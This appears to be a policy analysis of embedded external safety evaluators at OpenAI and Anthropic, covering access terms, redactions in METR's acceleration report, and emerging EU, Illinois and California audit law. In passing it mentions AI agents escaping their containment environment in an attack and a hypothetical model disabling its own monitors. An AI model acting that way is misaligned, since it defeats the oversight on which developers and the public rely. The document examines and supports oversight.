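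The engineer's story about the monitor shows how this would work. Even if OpenAI allowed the conversation, Apollo couldn't publish her account on its own. It could check the monitoring records it has access to and publish any gap it found there. If the records were missing, it could ask OpenAI to confirm that the monitor had been off. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

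The weakness is that OpenAI has more reason to confirm good news than bad. For example, if Apollo hears six reassuring facts and four worrying ones in conversation, OpenAI might attest to all six reassuring facts but only one of the worrying ones. If Apollo establishes another worrying fact by itself, its report can include six reassuring facts and two worrying ones. Every statement in the report would be true, but the worrying share would have fallen from 40% to 25%. The right to report refusals is therefore essential. Apollo should use it every time, and state how many requests it made and how many OpenAI declined.

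Attestation controls what the public learns, so it would be enough if OpenAI feared only that evaluators would publish gossip. The approved list controls what Apollo itself learns, which makes sense only as protection against evaluators who take secrets to rivals or let them slip. Cooling-off periods and confidentiality agreements already address that risk.

### Access to internal messages

According to Von Arx, none of OpenAI's evaluators can read the company's internal Slack messages. She asked people to imagine an "employee" who had no Slack access and could discuss company information only with approved co-workers.

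Messages are valuable because staff didn't write them for an evaluator. The messages would show when staff first noticed a problem, how seriously they took it and who disagreed. An interview months later depends on what people remember and are willing to admit. An evaluator could also learn from the messages which employees to ask to interview.

Charnock and colleagues list messaging channels among the ways evaluators could gather information, but full access would be hard to grant. Employees use these channels to discuss customers, lawsuits and one another. If they knew that outsiders were reading everything, they might start settling awkward matters by phone, and the developer's own safety staff would lose the record too. A reasonable first step would be to give evaluators access to the channels of the teams they are assessing, such as those where staff discuss the monitors' warnings. That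 would exclude most of the private material and still let evaluators see how a team handles a problem from day to day.

### The October dismissals

OpenAI dismissed three employees in October 2026, between Altman's pledge and the four agreements. In a Fortune opinion piece, *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch (2026) argued that the firings exposed the risks of self-policing. Koch helps AI whistleblowers speak out, so he is not neutral, but he probably hears from more worried employees than most people do.

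The firings don't by themselves show that OpenAI punished anyone for raising safety concerns or for talking to evaluators. To show that, someone would need to know what the three disclosed, to whom, and whether the company's rules allowed it. It would also help to know how OpenAI treated employees who broke similar rules for other reasons. A company can dismiss someone for a real breach of confidentiality even when the information concerns safety, or it can use such a breach as a pretext.

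The dismissals could discourage other employees whichever explanation is right. An engineer thinking of approaching Apollo will consider what might happen to her, and she probably can't tell how her colleagues' cases differ from her own. The duty to involve OpenAI makes this worse, because she can't ask an evaluator whether her concern matters without risking exposure. Legal protection for whistleblowers might reassure her, as might a written promise from OpenAI not to penalise anyone who honestly approaches an embedded evaluator.

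### Do OpenAI's terms meet Altman's pledge?

Criticism began as soon as OpenAI announced its agreements. Von Arx told NPR that the evaluators' access was very narrow and that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, objected that the company had set different terms for each evaluator, with time and access varying widely.

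Tomek Korbak, a former OpenAI employee, was the technical contact for the outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack. According to Pravda.ru's *Independent researchers claim OpenAI communication protocols hinder deep safety audits*, which largely follows the NPR report, he wrote that the terms contradict Altman's pledge and treat evaluators as contractors hired for specific tasks.

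OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, and that it expects to deepen these relationships and share what it learns. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, wrote that evaluators were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models that OpenAI's researchers use.

Ahmad's claim and the criticism can both be true, because access can be deep but narrow. Transluce will read the raw reasoning of an internal model, which few outsiders have done, but it will see only the tests that OpenAI selects. The reply about standards is weaker. The industry had no agreed standard by November, but Charnock and colleagues had proposed a detailed one in September, and METR had published its own proposals in October. Altman had also set a standard by promising employee-like access.

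A gradual start is easier to defend. Anthropic also gives new partners less access at first, so comparing METR's position there with Transluce's at OpenAI is slightly unfair. Comparing how the two companies treat METR is fairer. Anthropic gave METR roughly the same access as its own risk teams, while OpenAI limited METR's alignment assessment to one training run. OpenAI may have good reasons for this limit, but inexperience with METR isn't one of them, because by November METR had worked inside OpenAI twice and OpenAI had more evidence of METR's reliability than it had for most evaluators.

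Zvi welcomes the agreements because the evaluators are credible and the questions valuable, but he concludes that the agreements do not meet Altman's September pledge. OpenAI linked them to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, under which companies agreed to work with independent outside evaluators, and did not mention the pledge. Zvi worries that the company is retreating to the Accord's weaker promise. On the published terms, he is right that the pledge remains unmet.

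### Parity, escalation and continuity

Charnock and colleagues would add to access parity a rule that the developer should grant evaluators' requests for anything extra unless it has a specific reason to refuse, which it should tell them. Anthropic's arrangement comes close to parity, apart from the architecture. OpenAI's agreements take the opposite approach, giving evaluators a fixed list of resources and OpenAI the right to refuse more. Transluce's promise to publish its requests is a partial substitute for the rule, since a long list of refusals would embarrass OpenAI, but readers may not learn why OpenAI refused.

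The paper also recommends that assessments cover at least three subjects: how the developer monitors its internal agents, whether the models are aligned, and what permissions and security controls limit the agents. OpenAI's agreements cover the first two fairly well. None seems to focus on permissions and security controls, even though the Hugging Face attack began when agents escaped from the environment meant to contain them. METR has a broader role at Anthropic, where it can assess the company's practices and incidents in general.

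OpenAI does better on escalation, which means taking a serious or unresolved concern to someone with more authority. Charnock and colleagues want a senior employee to be accountable for responding to findings, and a board or other oversight body to hear unresolved concerns. Transluce can take a dispute about access or redactions beyond its OpenAI contact to the company's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee, an independent committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It can also go to the committee directly, and the committee will receive Transluce's full findings.

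This route is useful because a complaint can go to someone other than the person who refused the request. But it mainly covers disputes and the final report. If Transluce found in its second week that a model was disabling its own monitors, it would need someone to act the same day. For Anthropic, the paper suggests going to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the company's own oversight body, but Clubic's and NDTV's accounts of METR's terms mention no such route. METR's right to publish gives it some leverage, but it can't easily use that leverage while a weakness is still open to attack.

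An oversight body inside the company also can't force the company to keep its evaluators. Gyges argues that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it, and that METR has too few staff to act as a real check. Gyges wrote this a month before Anthropic published its terms, but nothing reported since would stop the company from ending the arrangement. Charnock and colleagues propose that evaluators eventually take the most serious unresolved concerns to a government body.

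Anthropic is well ahead on continuity. Charnock and colleagues want assessments to run continuously, with a targeted investigation after any serious incident or major change. They accept repeated visits of flexible length only as a temporary measure. METR's access at Anthropic is ongoing, while Apollo will leave OpenAI after four months and Transluce after six weeks.

Evaluators on a short visit can find a fault but often can't confirm that it has been fixed. After the monitoring review in July and August, OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reports that the two nonprofits had not verified this. A team that stayed could have repeated its attacks the following week. It would also know which questions to ask when the next model arrived, whereas a new team would first have to learn how the systems work.

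Continuous contact also gives an evaluator more time to become sympathetic to the people it assesses. If METR wanted a colleague from outside the embedded team to review its main judgments, Anthropic would have to let that colleague through METR's internal firewall.

Most of the published terms protect the developer's information, not the evaluator's tests. For example, Transluce can use its own tests on OpenAI's models, but OpenAI will supply the devices. Transluce may therefore have to put those tests on computers that OpenAI owns and can monitor.

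OpenAI's terms may improve. The company and Transluce intend to carry out a more complete assessment in early 2027, with broader and deeper access, but they have not settled the details.

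## Who decides what evaluators may publish?

An evaluator working inside a developer can learn far more than it is free to publish. Suppose the evaluator with the 200 tasks reports, from outside, that a model completes 120 of them. Publishing that score does the developer little harm. With access to training records, the evaluator might also discover that the model improved because of a new training method that needs half the usual computing power. Publishing that finding would help readers judge how soon a more dangerous model might arrive, but rivals would also learn what to try next.

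A person familiar with developers' past dealings with evaluators told Reuters that this kind of overlap leads to arguments and redactions. Deeper access makes the problem worse, because more of the evidence behind each finding belongs to the developer.

### Veto, approval and redaction

Contracts can give the developer several kinds of control over a report, and can give the evaluator a right to tell readers about them.

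| Term | What the developer can remove | What readers can still learn |
|---|---|---|
| Veto | The whole report | Possibly nothing, not even that the evaluation took place |
| Approval of the text | Any sentence, including the conclusions | Whatever wording the developer accepted |
| Redaction of listed categories | Only information on the list, such as customer data or model designs | The conclusions, and any evidence that isn't on the list |
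| Evaluator's right to disclose redactions | Nothing extra | That something is missing, and whether the conclusions depend on it |

A right to redact can give a developer nearly as much control over a report as a right to approve its text, if the list of what it may redact is broad enough. Reuters saw a contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. If "confidential" covers everything the evaluator learned on site, the developer can remove all the evidence and leave only the conclusions.

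A right to withdraw can also work like a veto. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) came from a pilot in which participating companies had no right to approve the final report. METR called this a meaningful improvement, since some of its earlier agreements had required approval. But until a company approved the use of its non-public information, it could leave the pilot silently and for any reason. Readers therefore couldn't tell whether a company had never joined or had left because it disliked the findings.

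### METR's assessment of acceleration at Anthropic

METR's report of 5 November 2026 shows how much a developer can remove from an evaluator's report without changing its conclusions. METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research and development. If AI helps build better AI, dangerous capabilities could appear before safety researchers are prepared for them.

METR's assessment ran from 12 August to 29 October. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR saw data on training, computing power and the performance of unreleased models, and interviewed staff. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its Responsible Scaling Policy, says this work began well before Anthropic's September pledge to host embedded evaluators and is separate from it.

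METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. An index of test scores that Anthropic uses had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, but stressed that this share was very uncertain. If the pace doubled and the causes add up, the models would have improved about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's help.

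METR also gave reasons why it might be wrong. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement. Progress may also have been unusually slow in the years used for comparison. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, an Associated Press report, adds that METR's team had some internal disagreements.

### What Anthropic removed

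METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. The public version, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), opens with an account of the redactions. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, which is much broader than a right to redact only agreed categories. METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could also disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing the redacted information.

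Some of the evidence left in the public report was weak. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that employees using the most capable internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. The ratings came from informal polls and interviews. METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because staff had put little effort into their answers and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. The public report includes this figure, which METR distrusts, but leaves out most of the evidence that persuaded METR.

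### What a reader can check

Readers can compare METR's 1.9 with the 1.7 that Anthropic had already published in the safety document for its Haiku 5.5 model. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic has not released. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi points out that someone looking only at public models could still argue that capability jumped once and then progressed at the old rate. He thinks the internal models' scores rule this out.

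Readers can see those scores but can't repeat the tests. They may eventually be able to test some of the models, but not all of them. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic has no plans to ship one of them, Model 2.

The 80% estimate is harder to check because it depends on judgments about how Anthropic does its research. METR's conclusion that it saw no convincing evidence of major bottlenecks over the next 12 months also depends on such judgments. That conclusion may be the most important claim in the report for anyone preparing for later models. But Zvi reports that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, and METR says its view of them changed several times during the assessment.

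METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its researchers and Anthropic's were both unsure how to put it together. This makes the redactions a bigger problem, because when experts who have seen the evidence are unsure what it means, other experts need to see it too. A summary from a trusted evaluator might have been enough if the redacted evidence had all supported one conclusion. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgment more than METR considers ideal.

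### Anthropic's defence

McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepts that they make METR's work harder to check. But he argues that publishing exactly what drives the acceleration would reveal commercially sensitive information and could give other developers a "roadmap" for going faster, which would worsen the risk that worries METR. He says that METR reached its conclusions with complete independence and that he agrees with many of them. Anthropic plans to publish its own analysis of its pace.

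The roadmap argument is a good reason to withhold a training method. It is a weaker reason to withhold a rough estimate of how much each cause contributed, or a general description of a possible bottleneck, although a competent rival might learn where to look even from these. The argument is also hard for outsiders to test, because a company that cared only about its competitors would probably have removed much of the same material.

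There is some evidence that Anthropic didn't simply remove whatever embarrassed it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's models of 15 July were low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR had read both a private version and the public version of Anthropic's August risk report, and said the public one understated the acceleration overall.

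*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how the public and private versions of the report differed. The public version said AI had made Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two and said it was more likely to be too high than too low, though the true figure could plausibly exceed two. Using figures from the private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97 times. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

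Anthropic's public wording was defensible because its best estimate was below two, but people who read only that version could not know how close to two the estimate was. To its credit, Anthropic allowed METR to publish the comparison. The episode shows that a summary's wording can mislead even if every statement in it is accurate.

### A veto without redactions

On 20 October, METR had published a review of another section of the August report, the one on misalignment in high-stakes settings. Anthropic held a veto over that review but redacted nothing. In November, Anthropic's formal power was narrower, but it used that power to remove most of the best evidence.

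This difference probably has more to do with the subject of each report than with the contract. Evidence about whether a model misbehaves is less useful to a rival than evidence about what makes research faster. Two reports can't establish a general rule, but they show that readers need to know both what power the developer had and how the developer used it.

An unused veto can still affect what an evaluator writes, in ways readers can't see by counting redactions. After METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI redacted non-public information from their report. Reuters says the two nonprofits also changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback. They said nothing else important to their conclusions was removed, and stood by their findings. But they also said that when drafting, editing and redacting, they took into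 account the risk of deterring developers from inviting evaluators in after serious incidents.

A report can also leave out evidence without redacting anything. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which covers Anthropic's February report, notes that Anthropic didn't ask METR to comment on any specific redactions. But Anthropic's report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal tests and a survey of how staff used the models. Anthropic summarised the results instead of publishing the evidence, and METR did not review whether that was appropriate.

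### The October negotiations

In September, Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later. Reuters' sources said both companies were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. By 8 October, Anthropic's position in talks with some evaluators appeared to have changed.

The companies feared that embedded staff would take secrets to rivals. According to one of the sources, the measures discussed included having the developer's employees watch the evaluators work and barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. These measures deal with leaks by individuals. They give a developer no reason to control a report's conclusions, and if they work, they should reduce its need to control the evidence.

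Anthropic replied that Reuters' description did not fit all of its discussions. It said it had told familiar evaluators that they controlled their methods, criteria, conclusions and publications. It reserved the right to comment on and approve new evaluators' reports while those evaluators learned how its models worked and built a relationship with the company. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. Its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions.

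METR's November report shows the limits of Anthropic's assurance. METR controlled its conclusions but not which evidence it could present to support them. The assessment began before the October talks, so Anthropic might offer METR different terms for future work.

Anthropic's approval rule for new evaluators gives the company the most control over those who have the least reputation to lose and most need another invitation. A new evaluator may well misunderstand a system it has just seen, but a right to comment would be enough for Anthropic to correct mistakes, while a right to approve also lets it block correct statements. To protect secrets while trust develops, Anthropic could redact them and let the evaluator say that material was redacted, as it did with METR.

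### How OpenAI treats what employees say

OpenAI's agreement with Apollo Research is stricter by default about information from conversations than METR's November terms with Anthropic were. Apollo needs independent proof or an attestation before it can publish what an employee says, whereas METR could include a non-public fact in its draft, and Anthropic had to decide whether to remove it.

Under terms like METR's, if the evaluator found the engineer's account that a monitor was off for a week credible, it would include the account unless Anthropic struck it out. If Anthropic did, the evaluator could tell readers if its conclusion depended on the missing fact. Under Apollo's terms, her account stays out by default, so delay favours OpenAI.

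Apollo's rule protects readers from gossip better than METR's terms do, but it protects them less well when a developer doesn't answer. OpenAI could keep the attestation rule but add a deadline, after which Apollo could report silence as a refusal.

### Remedies for disputed redactions

The most common proposal is to agree before the work begins on narrow categories of information that may be redacted. Charnock and colleagues recommend a narrowly defined right to redact sensitive information. The evaluator would keep editorial control, so a developer couldn't remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. They also want evaluators to say whether redactions materially affect the conclusions.

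Fixed categories of protected information would probably work well for a review of monitoring. The parties could agree to protect passwords, customer data and instructions for exploiting an unrepaired weakness, and the evaluator could publish almost everything else. Fixed categories would help less with a study of acceleration, because any reasonable list would include methods that could help rivals, and those methods are much of the evidence. There, the contract could require the developer to offer a less precise version, such as a range instead of an exact figure, before removing something entirely. Redactions could also expire after a year unless the developer gave a reason to renew them, since many technical secrets lose their value as other companies catch up.

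A neutral third party could settle disputes about whether a passage belongs in a protected category. It would have to understand the research well enough to judge whether a sentence would help a rival, and have no ties to either side, but few people meet both conditions. It would also need to decide quickly, because a warning about a model may be useless six months later. An arbitrator can only consider the disputes it receives, and an evaluator that needs the developer's goodwill may accept a bad redaction rather than contest it. The developer should therefore have to defend every material redaction, even if the evaluator doesn't object.

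The evaluator could instead send the unredacted report in confidence to the developer's board or a government body. In the November case, an unredacted report already existed. Confidential reporting would give the evidence to someone with more power to act on it, and rivals would learn nothing unless the report leaked. But a board has a duty to the company, and a government may have its own reasons to welcome fast progress. The public would have to trust the recipient as well as the evaluator, much as it has to trust bank supervisors whose reports stay secret. Confidential reporting is therefore best for urgent dangers and for details that really would help an attacker. It does little for outside researchers who want to test METR's reasoning.

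A second evaluator who reads everything would do more for them. METR has played a similar role for Anthropic's own reports. It received both the redacted and unredacted drafts for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). It again read the unredacted text for its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 4.6 and discusses the redactions Anthropic made for the public version. METR's reading of both versions of the August 2026 report also revealed the difference over the factor of two.

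In November, Anthropic removed evidence from what METR had written, so someone other than METR would have to do the second reading. That reviewer should answer two questions separately: whether the full evidence supports the conclusions, and whether the developer had good reason to withhold each important part. The second question should also cover evidence that the developer left out without marking a redaction. METR's review of the February report identified such evidence but did not judge whether leaving it out was appropriate.

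If a second evaluator separately reached the same conclusion, readers would have much better grounds for confidence. A disagreement would be worth publishing even if its details had to stay secret. The evidence still wouldn't be public, and another team would know the developer's secrets. Someone other than the developer should choose the second evaluator, because the developer might choose a friendly one. For a study like METR's, where the evidence is ambiguous and commercially valuable, a second evaluator looks like the most useful remedy.

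Charnock and colleagues would also require detailed public reports at least every quarter. Each would describe the evaluator's scope, findings, evidence and uncertainties, and list any recommendations the developer had not yet addressed. The developer would then publish which recommendations it intended to adopt and report on its progress. Frequent reports would give rivals more chances to infer a secret by comparing them, so evaluators would have to check each draft against what they had already published. But a fixed schedule would make it harder to suppress a finding quietly, because readers would notice a missing report.

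## What does the law require?

The evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI have only the rights those companies agreed to give them. Legislators in the EU, Illinois and California have begun to write rules, which differ on who picks the evaluator and what the evaluator may see.

| Rule | Who chooses and pays | Ties it bars | Access it guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice, for developers that sign it | The developer chooses | The evaluator must be independent | "Appropriate" access, information and time |
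| EU AI Act, Article 92 | The European Commission appoints experts | Experts must be independent of every AI provider | The model, including its source code |
| Illinois SB 315, audits from 2028 | The developer chooses and pays | A financial interest on either side; pay that depends on the result | "All materials reasonably necessary" |
| California AB 1405, compulsory registration from 2029 | Whoever wants the audit, normally the developer | Relationships likely to impair independence; auditing one's own work | None |
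| California SB 813, voluntary designation | The same | Pay that depends on the result; operational dependence | None |

The table omits California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act because neither requires an annual independent audit, as the law firm Morrison Foerster notes in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Both laws do impose safety and reporting duties on large developers.

### The EU's code and its reserve power

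The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but signing it gives a developer a recognised way to show that it complies with the AI Act. Signatories commit to having "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test their models (Appendix 3.5 of the safety chapter, quoted in Charnock and colleagues' paper on embedded assessments). According to the encyclopedia entry *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a developer can do without an external evaluator if its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies with the Code, or if it can't appoint a qualified evaluator.

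Both exceptions could prove generous. Similarity depends partly on benchmark scores, which developers can influence. Whether a qualified evaluator is available depends on the developer's terms, since an evaluator might refuse four days of access and a broad redaction right but accept 20 days and a narrow one.

The Code's wording on access is loose too. Charnock and colleagues explain in their paper on access levels that "appropriate" can mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative, which they match to their levels AL1, AL2 and AL3. Signatories to the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) accept that appropriate measures will often require at least the state of the art. Together, these suggest that evaluators should often get AL2, which combines grey-box access with substantial information about the model. But the matching is the researchers' own, and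 a developer could argue that best practice is whatever its competitors already do.

Article 92 of the AI Act is stronger. It applies from 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 92*. According to ai-act-law.eu, the Commission's AI Office can evaluate a model if the information already gathered is not enough to show whether the developer complies with the Act, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the Commission's scientific panel. The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the work and, according to the European Commission's *Article 92*, can request access through an API (a connection for sending requests to the model) or by other technical means.

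Members of the scientific panel must be independent of any AI provider. Agence Europe's *European Commission formalises creation of panel of experts to strengthen AI Office* reports that they may not work for a provider or have a contract with one during their two-year term, and that their declarations of interest are public.

Of all these rules, Article 92 comes closest to the Gujarat reform, because the company under examination doesn't choose its examiner. But the power is for particular cases, and most evaluations before release will still involve evaluators whom developers appoint. The ban on contracts could also exclude some of the best candidates for the panel, since someone who has signed a confidentiality agreement to work inside OpenAI arguably has a contract with a provider.

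### Illinois: a compulsory audit

Illinois became the third state to impose safety and reporting duties on large AI developers when its governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) says the law goes significantly further than those in California and New York because developers must hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year. The audit requirement begins in January 2028 and covers companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

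The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large developer to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. In the audit, the evaluator checks whether the developer has done so, which need not involve testing a model. The framework must describe how the developer uses third parties to assess those risks, but the Act sets no minimum amount of outside testing. It does not require a developer to let the evaluator with the 200 tasks run them.

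The developer chooses and pays the evaluator. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and payment can't depend on the result. The Act doesn't define "financial interest". The term clearly covers shares, but it may not cover a joint business group like the one Accenture and Anthropic run. The evaluator's report must at least list any conflicts of interest among the people who did the audit.

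The evaluator gets to see all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. But the developer can forbid notes and copies, and can require the evaluator to read everything on the developer's premises and keep it confidential. The Act doesn't mention interviews, and it is unclear whether "materials" includes the model itself.

Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* reports that amendments responded to concerns from Anthropic and others about evaluators' qualifications, audit content and the protection of proprietary information. Didech, a legislator, defended the audit requirement by pointing to specialist boutiques and large accounting firms that could do the work. This is more optimistic than Freedman's count of a few dozen capable organisations worldwide. The Act does enlarge the supply of evaluators, because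 a firm can meet the expertise requirement by contracting with specialists in frontier safety, so an accounting firm could win the work and bring in technical staff.

The developer must also publish the report within 30 days of receiving it. It may redact only what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law, and it must describe and justify its redactions as far as it safely can. This power is narrower than Anthropic's right to remove any non-public information from METR's November report, although a trade-secrets exception would probably have covered much of the same evidence. Under the Act, even the attorney general has a right to only the redacted version, so the state would struggle to judge whether a redaction was justified.

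### California: rules for evaluators, but no duty to hire one

California's AB 1405 requires evaluators to register with the state if they audit the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. A voluntary test of a model's hacking ability probably wouldn't count as such an audit. The law also bars any financial, business, employment or other relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair the evaluator's independence (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). This ban is broader than the Illinois rule and would make a joint business group much harder to defend.

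AB 1405 also bars an evaluator from auditing anything that it materially designed, developed, implemented or operated for the company. But the evaluator's report must describe, where appropriate, measures that would fix each deficiency it finds. Suggesting a fix is probably not the same as designing it, so if the company adopts those measures, the same evaluator could return the next year to audit fixes it had suggested.

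The rules on job changes restrict moves from company to auditor more than moves the other way. A person who had material responsibility for the subject of an audit while working at the company must wait 12 months before auditing it. ETO AGORA's *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)* preserves an earlier text that also made evaluators wait 12 months after an audit before taking a job with the company. The enacted law bans them from seeking or accepting such a job only while the audit is under way, so an evaluator could apply to the company right after finishing a favourable report.

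The evaluator gives its report to the company and has no duty to publish it. But the report must state any material gaps in the available evidence or access. Illinois requires a description of the methods and of the information reviewed, but not a list of what the evaluator asked for and didn't get.

SB 813 adds a voluntary higher tier of "independent verification organisations". According to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), which reproduces the enacted text, the state must consider whether an applicant's operations or management depend on the companies it assesses. Working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies will help develop the criteria, so developers will have some influence over who qualifies to assess them.

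AI Frontiers' essay on evaluators' conflicts of interest described a version of SB 813 that would have shielded compliant developers from liability, and reported that the bill had failed. The version that became law on 9 September has no such shield. It makes an audit relevant, but not conclusive, in lawsuits over harm caused by an AI model. Developers therefore have a reason to commission audits, but also a reason to prefer lenient evaluators, because a favourable audit will help them more in court than a critical one.

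According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026), Governor Newsom brought the start of both schemes forward to 2027 in an executive order of 18 September. In the same order, he asked for recommendations, by 16 November, on whether to place verification organisations inside frontier developers.

### Federal agreements and the FRONTIER Act

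The US government has relied on voluntary agreements. On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. Nobody can enforce the accord in court, so a company that picked a friendly evaluator or gave its evaluator little access would face only criticism.

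CAISI's testing agreements are voluntary as well. In *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, Hatheway (2026) reports that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined Anthropic and OpenAI in May. She argues that CAISI is not independent of industry, partly because it calls itself the industry's "primary point of contact" in government. CAISI doesn't need the developers' fees, so the influence she fears would have to come mainly from its need for access to their models. If a developer withdrew, CAISI would have to wait for a model's public release to test it.

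The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the House in July 2026, would make some external evaluation compulsory if passed. According to AI Frontiers, it would require the largest developers to retain licensed verification organisations, which would audit their risk management and report to federal overseers. Developers would typically still select and pay the organisations, but reporting to the government would make it harder to hide a bad result. The Act might also replace the Illinois audit, because Illinois lets developers comply with an equivalent federal law that the state has designated. Connecticut is piloting a smaller version, in which the state may approve up to five verification organisations whose certificates would help developers in court.

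### Can an employee safely talk to an evaluator?

If a developer's published framework promised continuous monitoring, the engineer who knows that a monitor was off for a week could reasonably believe that the developer had broken the Illinois Act. The Act protects "covered employees", those whose jobs involve assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Someone who maintains monitors probably qualifies. The Act bars her employer from punishing her for telling the state's emergency management agency, the attorney general, a federal authority, her managers, or a covered colleague with authority to investigate.

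An external evaluator isn't on that list, even when it is carrying out the audit the Act requires. A developer could apparently discipline an employee for telling an evaluator something that the Act would let her tell the attorney general. This part of the Act also doesn't prevent a developer from allowing only approved employees to speak to evaluators, as OpenAI does with Apollo. Illinois's general whistleblower law still applies, but it would be risky for an employee to assume that it covers a conversation with an evaluator over lunch.

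California's SB 53, on which Illinois modelled much of its Act, has similar protections. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* summarises them as covering whistleblowers who report serious risks. AB 1405 protects an evaluator's own employees if they report to the state that the evaluator has broken the rules. Employees of developers and evaluators can therefore report problems to the authorities, but these provisions don't clearly protect them when they talk to each other.

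The attorney general is a poor substitute for an evaluator here. The engineer may be unsure whether the gap in monitoring mattered, and she may not want to accuse her employer of breaking the law. An evaluator who already knows the monitoring system could tell her within minutes whether the gap was serious. A small amendment could add a developer's appointed evaluator to the list of protected recipients, and confidentiality rules could still apply to whatever the engineer said.

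### Do the laws regulate money more closely than access?

The law regulates money more closely than access in California, but not in general. California's two laws cover money and other ties in some detail and guarantee no access. Illinois fits this pattern less well because it combines a few short rules about money with a broad right to materials and a list of the security measures a developer may impose. The EU's Article 92 regulates both ties and access, with strict independence rules for the experts and an explicit power to obtain the model.

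The American rules on paying evaluators are also weaker than they look. Illinois and California restrict what an evaluator's fee may depend on, but they let the developer choose the evaluator. Gujarat's reform took that choice away from the plants, and California's registry resembles the certification system that failed in Gujarat. Neither state requires anyone to repeat a sample of the evaluators' work, although California's agency can investigate complaints.

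Day-to-day contact has the fewest rules. The Illinois and California texts don't require private interviews or a record of conversations between evaluators and developers. They also have no specific rule against a developer logging an evaluator's secret tasks. This matters little for an audit of documents, but an evaluator that also tests the model will need a contract to keep its tasks secret.

### How compelled access would change the bargaining

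SecureBio was promised five days to test OpenAI's Astra but got four. It could accept four days or refuse and learn nothing. A legal right to access improves an evaluator's position by changing what happens if the evaluator and developer can't agree.

In Illinois, a developer that refuses every evaluator faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. For the smallest company the Act covers, $1 million is less than 0.2% of annual revenue, so the publicity from a lawsuit might worry it more. The Act doesn't list withholding materials as a separate violation. The attorney general could argue that an audit without proper access doesn't meet the law's requirements, but a court would have to agree.

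The Act also strengthens evaluators more as a group than individually. Developers will have to hire an evaluator, but one that demands every document may lose the contract to another that asks for less. Compulsory audits could increase demand for lenient evaluators, as they seem to have done in Gujarat.

A developer can't replace an expert whom the Commission appoints under Article 92. This power to appoint experts could help other evaluators even if the Commission rarely used it, because a developer might offer METR or Apollo better terms to avoid an investigation by people it didn't choose. But this works only if developers believe the Commission has the staff and the will to investigate.

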